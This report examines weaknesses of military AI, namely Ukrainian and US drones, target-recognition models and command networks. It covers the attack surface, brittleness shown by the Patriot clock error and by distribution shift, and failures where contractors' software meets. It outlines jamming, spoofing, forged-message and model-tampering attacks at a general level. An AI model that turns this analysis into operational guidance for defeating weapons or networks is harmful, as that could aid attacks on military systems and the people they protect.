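# Brittle Software and Cyber Attack in Military AI: Contractors, Communications and Swarms

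## Military learning systems: their parts, their operators and their attackers

A military learning system is a weapon, sensor or command network whose behaviour comes partly from a model trained on data, not only from rules that programmers wrote. The most familiar example is a drone that picks out vehicles in its camera picture. Others include listening posts that tell a cruise missile from a helicopter by sound, and software that sorts hours of drone video so analysts see the busiest footage first.

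The war in Ukraine has brought such systems into wide use. Ukraine built about 2 million drones in 2024 and that year began buying 10,000 with AI functions, roughly one for every 200 built, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. By mid-2026 the proportion had clearly grown, since CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes automatic target recognition as routine in Ukraine and puts drones' share of strike missions at about 80 percent on both sides.

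### One drone, part by part

A crew launches a hypothetical drone from behind their own lines to look for enemy vehicles and, if the crew orders it, to strike one. Its reconnaissance parts are modelled on the Vector, a drone from the German-based firm Quantum Systems. Its strike parts are modelled on the ZIR kit, a Ukrainian module the size of a bar of soap that lets strike drones recognise and follow targets.

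The chain begins with a camera. The Vector carries day-and-night Boson cameras, while cheaper drones use cameras from more varied sources. Savchii, Kostiuk and colleagues interviewed Ukrainian manufacturers in late 2025 for the Snake Island Institute, a defence research centre. They estimate that Ukrainian firms supply about 14 percent of the thermal cameras in Ukrainian drones and almost none of the daylight ones, though these percentages rest on the manufacturers' own figures and may be quite inaccurate. Even the Ukrainian thermal cameras contain Chinese or European sensors and lenses. The drone also has a satellite navigation receiver, which works out its position from the timing of faint satellite signals. Both parts work by fixed rules and need no training. Because both armies jam satellite navigation, many drones also carry optical navigation, in which software compares the camera picture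 with stored maps and satellite images. On Ukraine's long-range drones, trained models do some of that matching.

The pictures then go to a small onboard computer, an Nvidia Jetson Orin in the Vector's case, which runs the recognition model. This model, a neural network, makes the drone a learning system. To train it, people draw boxes around the vehicles in a large collection of images and label them, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the network until its outputs match the labels. In flight, the network produces a box, a label and a score for each new frame. Its ability to recognize a tank comes from the labeled examples, so there is no written rule to inspect.

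Several groups contribute to such a model. In Ukraine, a defence ministry team called Avengers set the labelling standards, and volunteers and private firms did much of the labelling. Approved companies may train their own models on selections of the data inside a protected environment. The team also keeps a separate test set, with tanks in camouflage, in bushes and under anti-drone nets, to measure how often a model makes mistakes. ZIR's makers instead trained their model on open-source data, and much Ukrainian vision software draws on free programs such as YOLOv8, as the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* reports. In the same article, Kateryna Bondar of CSIS says the resulting models can tell a tank from a person, but not a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian.

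A planner turns the model's output and the crew's instructions into a course. For most of the flight, it uses conventional programming to follow a list of waypoints that people drew up beforehand. Long-range Ukrainian missions often have more than a thousand. The final approach combines conventional programming with machine learning. In a module from the Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law, one algorithm tracks the target, a second manages the flight, and a neural network keeps updating the target's outline as the target moves.

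Below the planner, the autopilot holds the drone steady and converts the course into motor speeds. Programmers write this part by hand, but they don't necessarily work for the company that sells the drone. ZIR, for example, uses ArduPilot, an open-source project. Savchii and colleagues put the Ukrainian share of flight controllers (the circuit boards that run autopilots) and motor-speed controllers at about a quarter, and the bare boards inside the Ukrainian ones come mostly from China.

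The radio link carries video and status reports down and commands up. The Vector uses a Silvus link with software that scans for interference and changes frequency when it finds any. The ground station at the other end is a screen and controls running the drone maker's program, which passes what the drone has found to a command network. Ukraine's network, Delta, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in Donbas. It now combines drone video, commercial satellite images, acoustic sensors, allied intelligence and reports that civilians send through chatbots. Delta is mostly ordinary software with trained models attached. American forces have no single counterpart. The Maven Smart System is the nominal backbone, but the services build their own systems on it or beside it, and CSIS complains that each drone manufacturer ships a control layer that works only for its own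 drones.

### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle of finding a target, choosing it and striking it. The most cited definitions of a person's place in it come from Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report written with a Harvard law clinic to argue for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. If a drone marks a vehicle on the screen and attacks only when the pilot gives the command, the human is in the loop. If the drone chooses and attacks the target by itself while an operator watches and can override it, the human is on the loop. If it does both with no human input, the human is out of the loop. Human Rights Watch added that where supervision is very limited, a weapon with a human nominally on the loop is in effect one with the human out of it.

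*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) attributes the scheme's popularity to its simplified account of how people relate to automated processes. One detail this account leaves out is that "the human" is usually a crew. A strike by one small drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone who watches the sensor and jamming displays, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to attack. The commander may see the target only on video.

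Another complication is that the three terms describe who chooses the target but not how long that person can call off the attack. With the "last-mile" guidance now common in Ukraine, the pilot selects a target on the screen and the drone completes the approach even if the radio link fails. The human is in the loop by the 2012 definition, because a person chose the target and gave the command, but nobody can call off the attack once the link is lost.

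The hardware does not determine which term applies either. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone that the American company Anduril has marketed as having an operator on the loop. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator in practice makes the final decision on each attack, which puts the human in the loop. A change of policy could put the operator on the loop without any change to the drone. Official terms divide these weapons differently. The US term "autonomous weapon system" covers both supervised and unsupervised machines, as Human Rights Watch's *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) noted.

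It is less certain than headlines suggest that any army has deployed drones with no human in the loop. The best candidate is Russia's V2U, which can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. CSIS writes that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy, but in the next sentence it calls the V2U fully autonomous.

### Accident, electronic attack and cyber attack

A drone may veer off course by accident, meaning that nobody set out to cause it. During a test in western Ukraine that the Kyiv Independent describes, light rain blurred a strike drone's camera, and the drone wandered for about 20 minutes before it found its way back to the target. Friendly jamming also counts as an accident because no enemy aimed it at the drone, although it works by the same physics as an attack and may look like one on the pilot's screen. Vadym Sukharevskyi said, while he was commander of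 Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, that friendly jamming frequently interfered with Ukrainian drones.

Electronic attack, the offensive part of electronic warfare, uses electromagnetic energy to disrupt, degrade or destroy an enemy's equipment. The *EW Glossary of Terms* (2026) from the Association of Old Crows, the field's professional society, lists jamming radars and spoofing GPS as examples. Jamming drowns a wanted signal in interference, while spoofing sends a false signal that the receiver accepts as true. A cyber attack instead blocks or damages computers and data, or manipulates them so that something fails in the physical world.

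The definitions of electronic attack and cyber attack overlap because a drone's radio is also a computer's network connection. When the US Army asked its own cyber institute at West Point to separate the two, Olson, Catudal and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Electromagnetic Attack from Offensive Cyberspace Actions*, concluded that a sharp line was impractical. They proposed describing any transmission in four layers, which from bottom to top are power, waveform, protocol and message. On a drone's control link, an attack on the power layer is plain jamming, which overwhelms the receiver. An attack on the waveform manipulates the shape or timing of the signal. An attack on the protocol abuses the rules by which radios exchange information, as when a forged notice disconnects a device from a Wi-Fi network. An attack on the message uses a well-formed transmission with false content, such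 as an invented order or a fake report of the drone's position. Electronic attack and cyber attack become hard to tell apart near the top of these layers.

Olson and colleagues also compare attacks by delivery (whether the effect passes through anyone else's systems), depth (how far it spreads past the first target) and determinism (how completely the attacker can determine the result in advance). Jamming tends to be direct, shallow and predictable from power, distance and frequency. A corrupted software update is indirect, deep and hard to predict. It may travel through a supplier's servers, and its effects depend partly on the systems it reaches. Power and line of sight confine a jammer to an area, whereas tampered software can affect every machine that installs it, wherever that machine is.

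### The attack surface

A system's attack surface is the set of points on its boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. That is the definition in NIST's *attack surface*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute. A point on the surface need not be a vulnerability, which is a weakness that an attacker can actually reach and use. For the imagined drone, the surface looks like this:

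| Part | What comes in | What an enemy might get out |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Light from the scene, including decoys and camouflage | Stored pictures |
| Satellite navigation receiver | Satellite signals, and any others on the same frequencies | Record of past positions |
| Recognition model | Training images, labels, replacement models | The model itself |
| Planner and autopilot | Mission files, open-source code, software updates | Route and intended target |
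| Radio link | Commands and interference | Video, and the transmitter's location |
| Ground station | The crew's inputs, updates, files from other devices | The crew's identity and plans |
| Command network | Reports from other drones, sensors, allies and civilians | A map of both armies |
| Boards and chips | Whatever the factory built in | Design details |

Some of these points are far easier to reach than others. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) ranks satellite navigation among the most vulnerable hardware and describes spoofing as common and relatively easy. Designers cannot close off the camera, because a machine that recognises targets has to process images of whatever the enemy puts in front of it. Both armies in Ukraine put out inflatable tanks and false artillery positions as decoys.

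Much of what the table lists enters before take-off, through training data, updates and parts, so a secure radio offers only limited protection. Zeniewski points out in *UAVs at crossroads of modern warfare and cyber security* that large military drones such as the American MQ-9 Reaper and the Turkish Bayraktar TB2 have strong encryption and secure links, but can still be vulnerable through their updates, ground stations or supply chains.

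### Three claims to test

Critics of military AI draw three conclusions from an arrangement of this kind. One is that attackers can get in through the interfaces between suppliers' software, where each component relies on assumptions about the other. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), which reports on a series of expert workshops, gives an early version of this argument: autonomous systems inherit the weaknesses of a deep supply chain and of open-source software, and combining unlike parts may add new ones. The imagined drone could have such a weakness, because for fixed-wing aircraft ZIR supplies little more than wiring and components and leaves camera placement and balance to the aircraft's manufacturer. But fitting the kit to a new drone takes between several weeks and a month of manual adjustment, so someone does look at how the parts fit together. A single company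 that writes all the software itself can also make mistakes, so to support their claim critics need cases where the flaw lay between the parts and each part worked as its maker intended.

A second claim is that jamming or falsifying communications weakens human control. There is little doubt that unmanned systems depend on communications, and CSIS writes that most fall or drift off course when the link is cut. A drone that crashes has not escaped human control in the sense that worries critics. That problem can arise from autonomous navigation, the remedy for jamming, because a crew may be unable to recall a drone that can finish its mission without a link. Ukrainian interviewees told CSIS that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Those figures come from people who make and use the equipment, but even half the gain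 would be a powerful reason to adopt it. False messages raise a separate worry, since a crew can keep its full formal authority but base its decisions on false information.

The third claim concerns swarms, which are groups of machines that coordinate by exchanging messages, not just many machines launched together. Each exchange is another input that an attacker could exploit. If every member communicates with every other, ten drones have 45 links between them and a hundred have 4,950. Olson and colleagues give the example of an attack that makes one machine pass a self-destruct message to the rest. But the number of links overstates the risk. Links that run the same software share the same flaws, so the thousandth may add no new kind of weakness. A swarm that can lose members and carry on may also be harder to stop than a single aircraft. Whether a swarm is more vulnerable overall depends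 on what each machine accepts from its neighbours without checking.

### What an attacker may want

Engineers usually divide the security of a link into availability (it works when needed), integrity (nobody has altered what it carries) and confidentiality (outsiders cannot read it). An attacker's aims are roughly the opposites of these, with two aims corresponding to integrity.

An attacker's simplest aim is denial, which means stopping the drone from doing its job. A brief interruption can be enough. Around valuable equipment, Russian units place portable jammers that reach only 200 to 300 metres, which is enough to break a pilot's control in the final seconds of an approach. Deception leaves the drone working but gives it false information, so that it uses its warhead on a decoy or flies to the wrong place. This is harder than jamming but may be more effective, because a convincing decoy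 doesn't alert the pilot the way heavy interference on the display does.

In a takeover, an attacker takes control of the machine from its crew. This can happen by means other than radio. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (2025) lists unauthorised control as an effect of tampering with a drone's trained model. Capturing a drone gives attackers another opportunity, so the VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian guidance system, requires a PIN before each mission to activate its targeting function.

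Unlike a jammer, an attacker who wants information benefits most while the drone keeps working normally. Its video shows what the other side is watching, and its transmissions can help locate the crew. Enemy engineers can also learn from a wreck. CSIS found that they can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, and Ukrainian developers encrypt the onboard software so that copying the recognition model takes much longer.

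## Brittleness: failure outside the conditions a system was built for

A brittle system works well under the conditions its makers expected and fails sharply outside them. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, wrote in 2020 that brittle AI occurs when an algorithm "cannot generalize or adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions". Defense One quoted this definition in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Hand-written software can also fail in this way.

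A brittle program may fail while doing exactly what its programmers intended, because they never considered the situation it is in. It need not contain a bug, which is a mistake that makes a program do something its programmers did not intend, possibly under ordinary conditions.

Brittleness also differs from low average accuracy. A model that recognises 60 percent of vehicles in all weathers is poor, but its users know what to expect. A model that recognises 95 percent in sunshine and 10 percent in fog may have a better average, but users can't tell from the average that it fails in fog. The American Maven system has had both problems. According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, it was correct roughly 60 percent of the time overall, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and less than 30 percent of the time in bad weather or poor visibility.

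Brittleness becomes a vulnerability only when an attacker can reach and exploit it. Snow, for example, can blind a drone without any enemy action.

### The Patriot clock

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. The Patriot air-defence battery protecting the air base there did not fire at it. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the GAO, traced the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

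Patriot's designers had expected it to be used in Europe, against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound, with batteries that moved every few hours to avoid detection. In the Gulf, the batteries mostly stayed in one place and faced Scud missiles flying at about five times the speed of sound. To follow a Scud, the computer used the missile's speed and the time of the last radar detection to predict where it would appear next. The computer then processed only the echoes from that area, called the range gate, and identified an object as a Scud if it appeared there.

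The system's clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number, so the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, one tenth has no exact form. Its digits, 0.000110011001100…, repeat forever, as those of one third do in decimal. The computer's registers held only 24 bits and cut the digits off, which left a value too small by about one part in a million. Each tick therefore lost about 0.000000095 of a second. In 100 hours the clock ticks 3.6 million times, and 3,600,000 × 0.000000095 comes to about 0.34 seconds. GAO calculated how far the range gate would shift as the error grew:

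| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours the gate had moved by half its width, and the system could no longer track a Scud. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100. (At the Scud speed that GAO gives elsewhere in its report, the final shift would be nearer 575 metres, which is still far too much.)

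Rounding caused this only because a software update was incomplete, as the computer scientist Robert Skeel explained in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* in July 1992. Tracking depends on the interval between two radar pulses. If both times are short by the same one part in a million, so is the interval, and the error is trivial. But programmers adapting Patriot to faster missiles had written a more accurate time conversion and inserted it in only some of the about half a dozen places in the program that needed it. The computer therefore subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, which left the whole accumulated error in the answer.

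An ordinary bug made the Patriot system at Dhahran brittle with respect to running time. It would hardly have affected a battery that moved every few hours. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock to zero. Four days before the attack, the Army warned its crews about "very long run times" but did not say how long that was, because officials presumed that nobody ran a battery long enough to lose a target. Even with a correct clock, the Patriots might not have saved the barracks, since Skeel notes serious doubts about whether they could hit Scuds at all.

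In February 2007, the navigation and communications software of American F-22 fighters failed as the aircraft crossed the International Date Line on a flight from Hawaii to Japan. According to the military news site StrategyPage (2007), rebooting worked for only some of the pilots, and the aircraft that still had faulty navigation followed the others back to Hawaii.

### How trained models become brittle

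Engineers could eventually find the faulty lines in Patriot's code, but a trained model has no such lines. Its training does not directly constrain what it does with images unlike those it learned from. Engineers use the term distribution shift for a difference between the conditions of training and use, such as a new season, camera, altitude or country.

Military models can encounter such a shift on their first flight. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a collection of public photographs of military vehicles, most of them high-quality and centred on the vehicle. It compares them with frames from videos of the war in Ukraine and footage from field trials in France and Norway, where vehicles are small, camouflaged or partly hidden by bad weather.

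Networks also learn to use whatever separates the labels in the training images, whether or not it belongs to the object. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured this in radar images, which show the ground through cloud and at night. The standard test set, MSTAR, contains ten types of military vehicle, and modern networks name them with about 99 percent accuracy. Shaya blanked out the vehicle in every image, leaving a narrow frame of ground around the edge, and trained a network on what remained. It named the missing vehicle correctly 73 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for random guessing. The ground evidently differs between vehicle types, but the collection details that might explain why are not public.

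This proves that a shortcut exists in the images, but not that a network given the whole image relies on it. Shaya's work on a newer dataset, with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of terrain, comes closer to showing that. A network trained on sandstone and bare soil scored 97 percent on new images from the same terrain, but 23 percent on vehicles among factories, city streets and woodland. Hiding most of the background raised the score on the new terrain to 31 percent, so the background had been misleading the network, but it can explain only a small part of the drop. A network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images did no better on the new terrain.

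Some changes cause much less trouble. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduced the newer dataset, reports no good method for handling new scenes and viewing angles, but reports that two existing networks perform very well when the radar's frequency band or polarisation changes.

### Confidence that does not fall with accuracy

A recognition model is calibrated if its confidence scores match its accuracy, so that answers scored 0.8 are right about 80 percent of the time. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detection research, warns that calibration often breaks under distribution shift, so wrong detections can get high scores and correct ones low scores. The same network computes both the answer and the score from the same features, so the score does not necessarily fall when those features stop being useful.

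The US Air Force came across the problem in a trial that Major General Daniel Simpson disclosed in 2021. An experimental target-recognition program had first worked with a sensor that viewed one surface-to-surface missile at a slant. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. It was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", Simpson said, while its confidence was 90 percent. He blamed the training data, not the algorithm. These are round numbers from a talk about one experimental program. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so it is unclear which change caused the errors.

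Shaya's experiments isolate the effect of the radar's downward viewing angle by holding the amount of training data constant. Networks trained and tested at a single angle were 83 to 89 percent accurate. When the test angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, average accuracy was 57 percent. At 30 degrees it was 39 percent, and at 45 degrees 26 percent.

Adding training images from the new angle for only some vehicle types made the network worse at recognising the others. Shaya included these images for 30 types and withheld them for the other ten. At a 45-degree gap, accuracy on those ten fell to 9 percent, compared with 22 percent when no vehicle type had images at the new angle. In about 90 percent of cases, the network gave the name of one of the 30 types it had been shown from that angle. It had apparently learned to treat the angle as a clue to the vehicle's identity. It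 recognised the 30 types 69 percent of the time, so the system would have seemed to a user to be working.

Engineers can correct the scores separately, but this doesn't restore accuracy. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes research on street scenes in which recalibration made a detector's scores more reliable in fog, but the detector still became worse at locating objects. More reliable scores help an operator decide whether to trust a detection, but they don't help with objects the detector misses.

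### Darkness and fog

Those misses were the main finding of *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026), which tested software that finds people in drone pictures for search and rescue. The study ran three detectors of quite different designs on two sets of daylight images, both clear and degraded with simulated smoke, dust, rain, darkness and other conditions. On the clear images, the detectors found between 75 and 89 percent of the people. With the light cut to about a twentieth, equivalent to a dim dusk, all three found nobody in either set. This failure is not visible on the screen, because a frame in which the software has missed everyone looks the same as an empty one.

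The effect of rain depended on the image set. In one set, the heaviest rain made the detectors miss at most 11 percent of the people they had found without rain. In the other, it made them miss nearly everyone, but the simulated streaks grew with the size of the picture and were much longer relative to the people than in the first set, so the comparison is weak evidence about real rain. Vinaykumar and Kamasani also tried one detector on 300 real night photographs, where it found 2 of 759 people. Those photographs show lit city streets, but the detector was trained on images of countryside, so darkness may not be the only cause.

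Many military drones carry thermal cameras, which don't need daylight, but thermal images also change with conditions. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) notes substantial differences within and between infrared drone datasets, which vary in time of day, altitude, sensor and weather.

Fog causes a similar problem for air defence. Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, added ten levels of artificial fog to video of drones filmed from the ground. A standard measure of detection quality fell by 96 percent from clear air to the thickest fog. Most of the loss came in light to moderate fog, a pattern that a test comparing only "clear" with "foggy" could easily miss.

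### What the largest models can and cannot do

The detectors in these experiments are small, specialised networks of a kind that can run on a drone. The largest general-purpose models are far more capable and have entered military use through command networks. Air Force Times reported in March 2026 that Maven used Anthropic's Claude to help rank targets.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 such models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The best five models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when a family counted only if the model was consistently right across all four variants and repeated tries. Weaker models lost far more, up to 80 percentage points between their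 best and their consistent performance.

Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and more time to reason helped the models much less there than on text. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five earlier models got wrong at least once, so the failure rates are higher than a random sample of easy questions would give. Still, the gap between variants is a mild form of brittleness. The best models can do all these tasks, but they sometimes fail when the question changes slightly or when they try it again.

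### Whether an enemy can exploit it

To exploit a brittle system, an enemy must find a condition in which the system fails and be able to produce that condition at the right time and place. Critics of military AI often assume that an enemy can do both.

An enemy can't exploit many of the conditions that make a system fail. GAO's account doesn't suggest that Iraq knew about the problem with Patriot's clock, and an Iraqi launch crew couldn't tell how long a particular battery had been switched on. The date line is fixed, so an enemy can't put it in a squadron's path. The viewing angles that cause a radar model to fail depend mostly on the side flying the radar.

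An army can choose or create other conditions itself. It can wait for dusk, park its vehicles among factory buildings instead of in an open field, or make smoke. In Vinaykumar and Kamasani's tests, the heaviest simulated smoke cut one detector's success from 89 to 39 percent. An army can also use camouflage, which is cheaper still. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) notes that in close-up pictures foliage and netting usually leave a vehicle visible but hide the details that distinguish similar types. Ihor Matviyuk, whose company Aero Center builds drones for the Ukrainian front, told Military Times, in the article that Air Force Times carried, that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets "because they are all still camouflaged". Camouflage also hides targets from people, however, and Matviyuk did not compare automatic targeting with pilots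 searching unaided.

An army may be able to find the weak point without access to the enemy's software. It can hide its vehicles in several ways and count which ones survive, or it can experiment on freely available models and hope that the enemy's have the same weaknesses. The evidence on shared weaknesses is mixed. All three of Vinaykumar and Kamasani's detectors failed at the same light level despite their different designs. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) found that where five or more large models failed the same visual task, typically 80 percent of them failed for the same reason. But *HumanVQA* (2026) tested eleven strong models on 518 picture questions that nearly everyone answers correctly, and only two of the questions were answered incorrectly by nine or more models. Leaving aside images crafted to deceive a particular model, an attacker would probably do better to rely on natural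 conditions such as darkness than on any single odd picture.

The system's owner can also learn where it fails, and then the enemy gains less. A drone can measure ambient light and warn its crew when there is too little. Because a radar system's viewing angle is known, Shaya proposes that the system pass an image to a human analyst whenever the nearest training images were taken from a very different angle. Matviyuk's firm leaves the final strike decision to an operator and regards automatic targeting as suited to large offensives against uncamouflaged targets. Under such rules, an enemy who creates the conditions in which the system fails takes away a useful function but is less likely to cause a strike on the wrong target.

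### The reply from retraining

Defenders of these systems also argue that a model fails in unfamiliar conditions only until someone trains it on them. An army that flies drones every day collects pictures of each new camouflage pattern, and if it can retrain its models within days, the enemy has little time to exploit a pattern that fools them.

Laboratory results support part of this. Levy Birkental and colleagues trained a second detector on a mixture of clear and foggy pictures. It did better than the first at every level of fog and lost only 9 percent of its accuracy in clear air, although it still collapsed in the thickest fog. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) describes a project of Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army Research Laboratory that adapted vehicle detectors to new areas without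 the full labelling that training normally needs. The adapted detectors outperformed ones trained only on the original area by 4 to 23 percent.

Training on simulated conditions is less dependable. Vinaykumar and Kamasani retrained their detectors on moderately darkened images, and the share of people detected in the darkest images rose from zero to between 6 and 19 percent. On the real night photographs, the retrained detector found 4 of 759 people, up from 2 before retraining. Training on real pictures would presumably work better, but *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) notes that collecting and labelling them in bad weather is expensive and hard to control. Armies also have very few pictures of some objects. Defense One pointed out that a car company can photograph pedestrians from every side, while the Pentagon can't do the same with Russian or Chinese missiles.

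A software fix also has to reach the field in time. On 16 February 1991 the Army released software that fixed Patriot's clock, but it arrived in Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the Scud struck. According to *Deadly Round-Off Error* (Saǧlam, 2016), the tapes did not leave the United States until 23 February and did not have top delivery priority. Armies can now send an update over a network in minutes, but checking it takes longer. Skipping the check is risky because a change that helps in one condition may do harm in another. When Vinaykumar and Kamasani retrained the three detectors for darkness, one improved on average in the other conditions, but another became noticeably worse in 17 of the 24. Something similar happened with Patriot, when programmers updating it for the war inserted the time conversion in some places but not others.

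## Seams: where different contractors' software meets

The error in Patriot's clock was in a program that one company, Raytheon, was responsible for. Newer weapons and command networks often combine programs from many firms, and the combination can fail even when every program does what its makers intended. These failures happen at seams, the joins between components made by different parties. Each component relies on assumptions about the other that nobody may have checked.

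Suppose one firm's recognition module reports a target's height above sea level, and another firm's planner treats it as height above the ground. Both programs pass their makers' tests. If the target is a truck on a plateau 300 metres above sea level, the drone aims 300 metres too high.

A bug inside one component is easier to deal with, because its maker can find it by testing that component alone and fix it without anyone else's agreement. Neither firm would find the height error that way, and each could reasonably argue that the other should change. A backdoor has to be planted deliberately and can affect a single supplier's product, whereas a seam can be dangerous even when everyone involved is honest. An attacker may also combine these weaknesses, getting in through a bug in one program and reaching the rest through a badly designed seam.

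### What goes wrong at a join

The height error comes from mismatched assumptions, which may also have misled the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on it. *Machine Failing*, Jeffrey Ding's study of how software contributes to military accidents, retells a reconstruction by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway. The ship's combat system, Aegis, gave every aircraft a track number. It apparently switched the airliner to a number that a nearby ship, the USS Sides, had entered, and matched the old number to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. The crew then asked for an update on the old number. If Dotterway is right, they received data on the Navy aircraft, which would explain why several of them reported that the airliner was descending. The two ships belonged to the same navy, but the same problem can occur between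 contractors' programs if one treats a number as permanent and another does not.

A seam can also fail because each party leaves a security duty to the other. The maker of a component may provide a way to check who is sending commands but leave it switched off, expecting the firm that assembles the system to switch it on. That firm may expect the component to arrive with its protections working. A contract can settle whose job this is, but many don't. *Vulnerabilities in Weapons Systems*, an essay by Bruce Schneier and Tarah Wheeler, says that GAO examined five weapon programmes in 2021 and found that the Pentagon had left cybersecurity requirements out of the contracts for three of them.

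The remaining problem is excess trust. Engineers say one component trusts another when it acts on what the other sends without checking it. A flaw in a weather application matters little if the application can only display weather, but if it can also read every file on the network, an attacker who takes it over can read them too.

### How many joins there are

Each of *k* components can pair with *k* − 1 others. The product *k*(*k* − 1) counts every pair twice, so there are *k*(*k* − 1)/2 possible pairwise joins. Six components have 15 possible joins and twelve have 66, so doubling the components more than quadruples the possible joins.

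Real designs have fewer joins, because most components have no reason to communicate directly. In the imagined drone, the camera sends pictures to the onboard computer and has no connection to the motor controllers. Six components in a chain have five joins. Twelve components that communicate only through a central hub have twelve joins, one each, but every message then depends on the hub.

The formula can also understate the problem. Components sometimes affect each other without being linked. Ding recounts that in the 2003 Iraq war, when Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false missile tracks on the screens. A single join can also involve many assumptions about units, timing, message formats and who checks the sender's identity. If a firm later replaces one of twelve fully connected components, engineers have to recheck up to eleven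 joins.

### Two accidents with Navy drone boats

In July 2025 the US Navy held a test off California to show off the Pentagon's autonomous drone boats. One boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software fault, another ran into its starboard side, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water. The boats came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. Reuters, which obtained videos of the collision, also described an accident a few weeks earlier, when a BlackSea boat suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it. The support boat's captain was thrown into the water and was rescued, but declined medical attention.

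Neither accident involved an attacker. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both resulted from a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomous software. The company that builds a boat does not always supply the software that steers it, so these breakdowns would be failures at a seam.

The explanation comes only from that anonymous source, who did not say which messages failed or how much the human errors contributed. After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had acquired technology for the tests, indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris. The company had supplied software to control some of the boats. Reuters did not report that this software caused either accident, and L3Harris says it stands behind the product's safety. The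 Pentagon did not answer questions about the cause.

In April, the Navy office that buys the boats had announced a successful demonstration of the software that controls BlackSea's vessels. A demonstration can succeed without covering unusual situations, such as a boat under tow or a stalled boat in the way. An accident of this kind suggests that the connection between different contractors' software is unreliable, but it is weak evidence that an enemy could reach that connection.

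### The Army's battlefield network

An internal US Army memo gives better evidence about access. It concerns Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a network the Army wants to connect its soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. In July 2025 the Army gave Anduril a $100 million contract to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller firms, and Anduril said it had one working in a field test eight weeks later. In the memo, written on 5 September, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the prototype, said the Army should treat it as "very high risk", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*.

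Chiulli found that any authorised user could open all the applications and data, regardless of security clearance or need, and that the system kept no log of what users did. It also ran applications from outside companies that the Army had not assessed for security. One contained 25 high-severity code flaws, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities that still needed to be assessed. Chiulli worried that an enemy could get in and stay there unnoticed. In *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, Pomerleau quotes Chiulli's further complaint that there seemed to be "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight.

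The vulnerability counts mostly describe possible bugs inside applications, and some of the 200 or more in each may be harmless. The seam was in how the platform handled these applications. It accepted them before anyone had checked them and placed few limits on what a user could reach. A flaw in a minor application could therefore expose unrelated information, and without a log the Army might never find out.

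Palantir replied, "No vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform." That may be true without contradicting Chiulli, who was describing the whole system and the applications it hosted. Anduril called the findings "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with them during normal development. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the assessment had helped the Army rank and reduce vulnerabilities.

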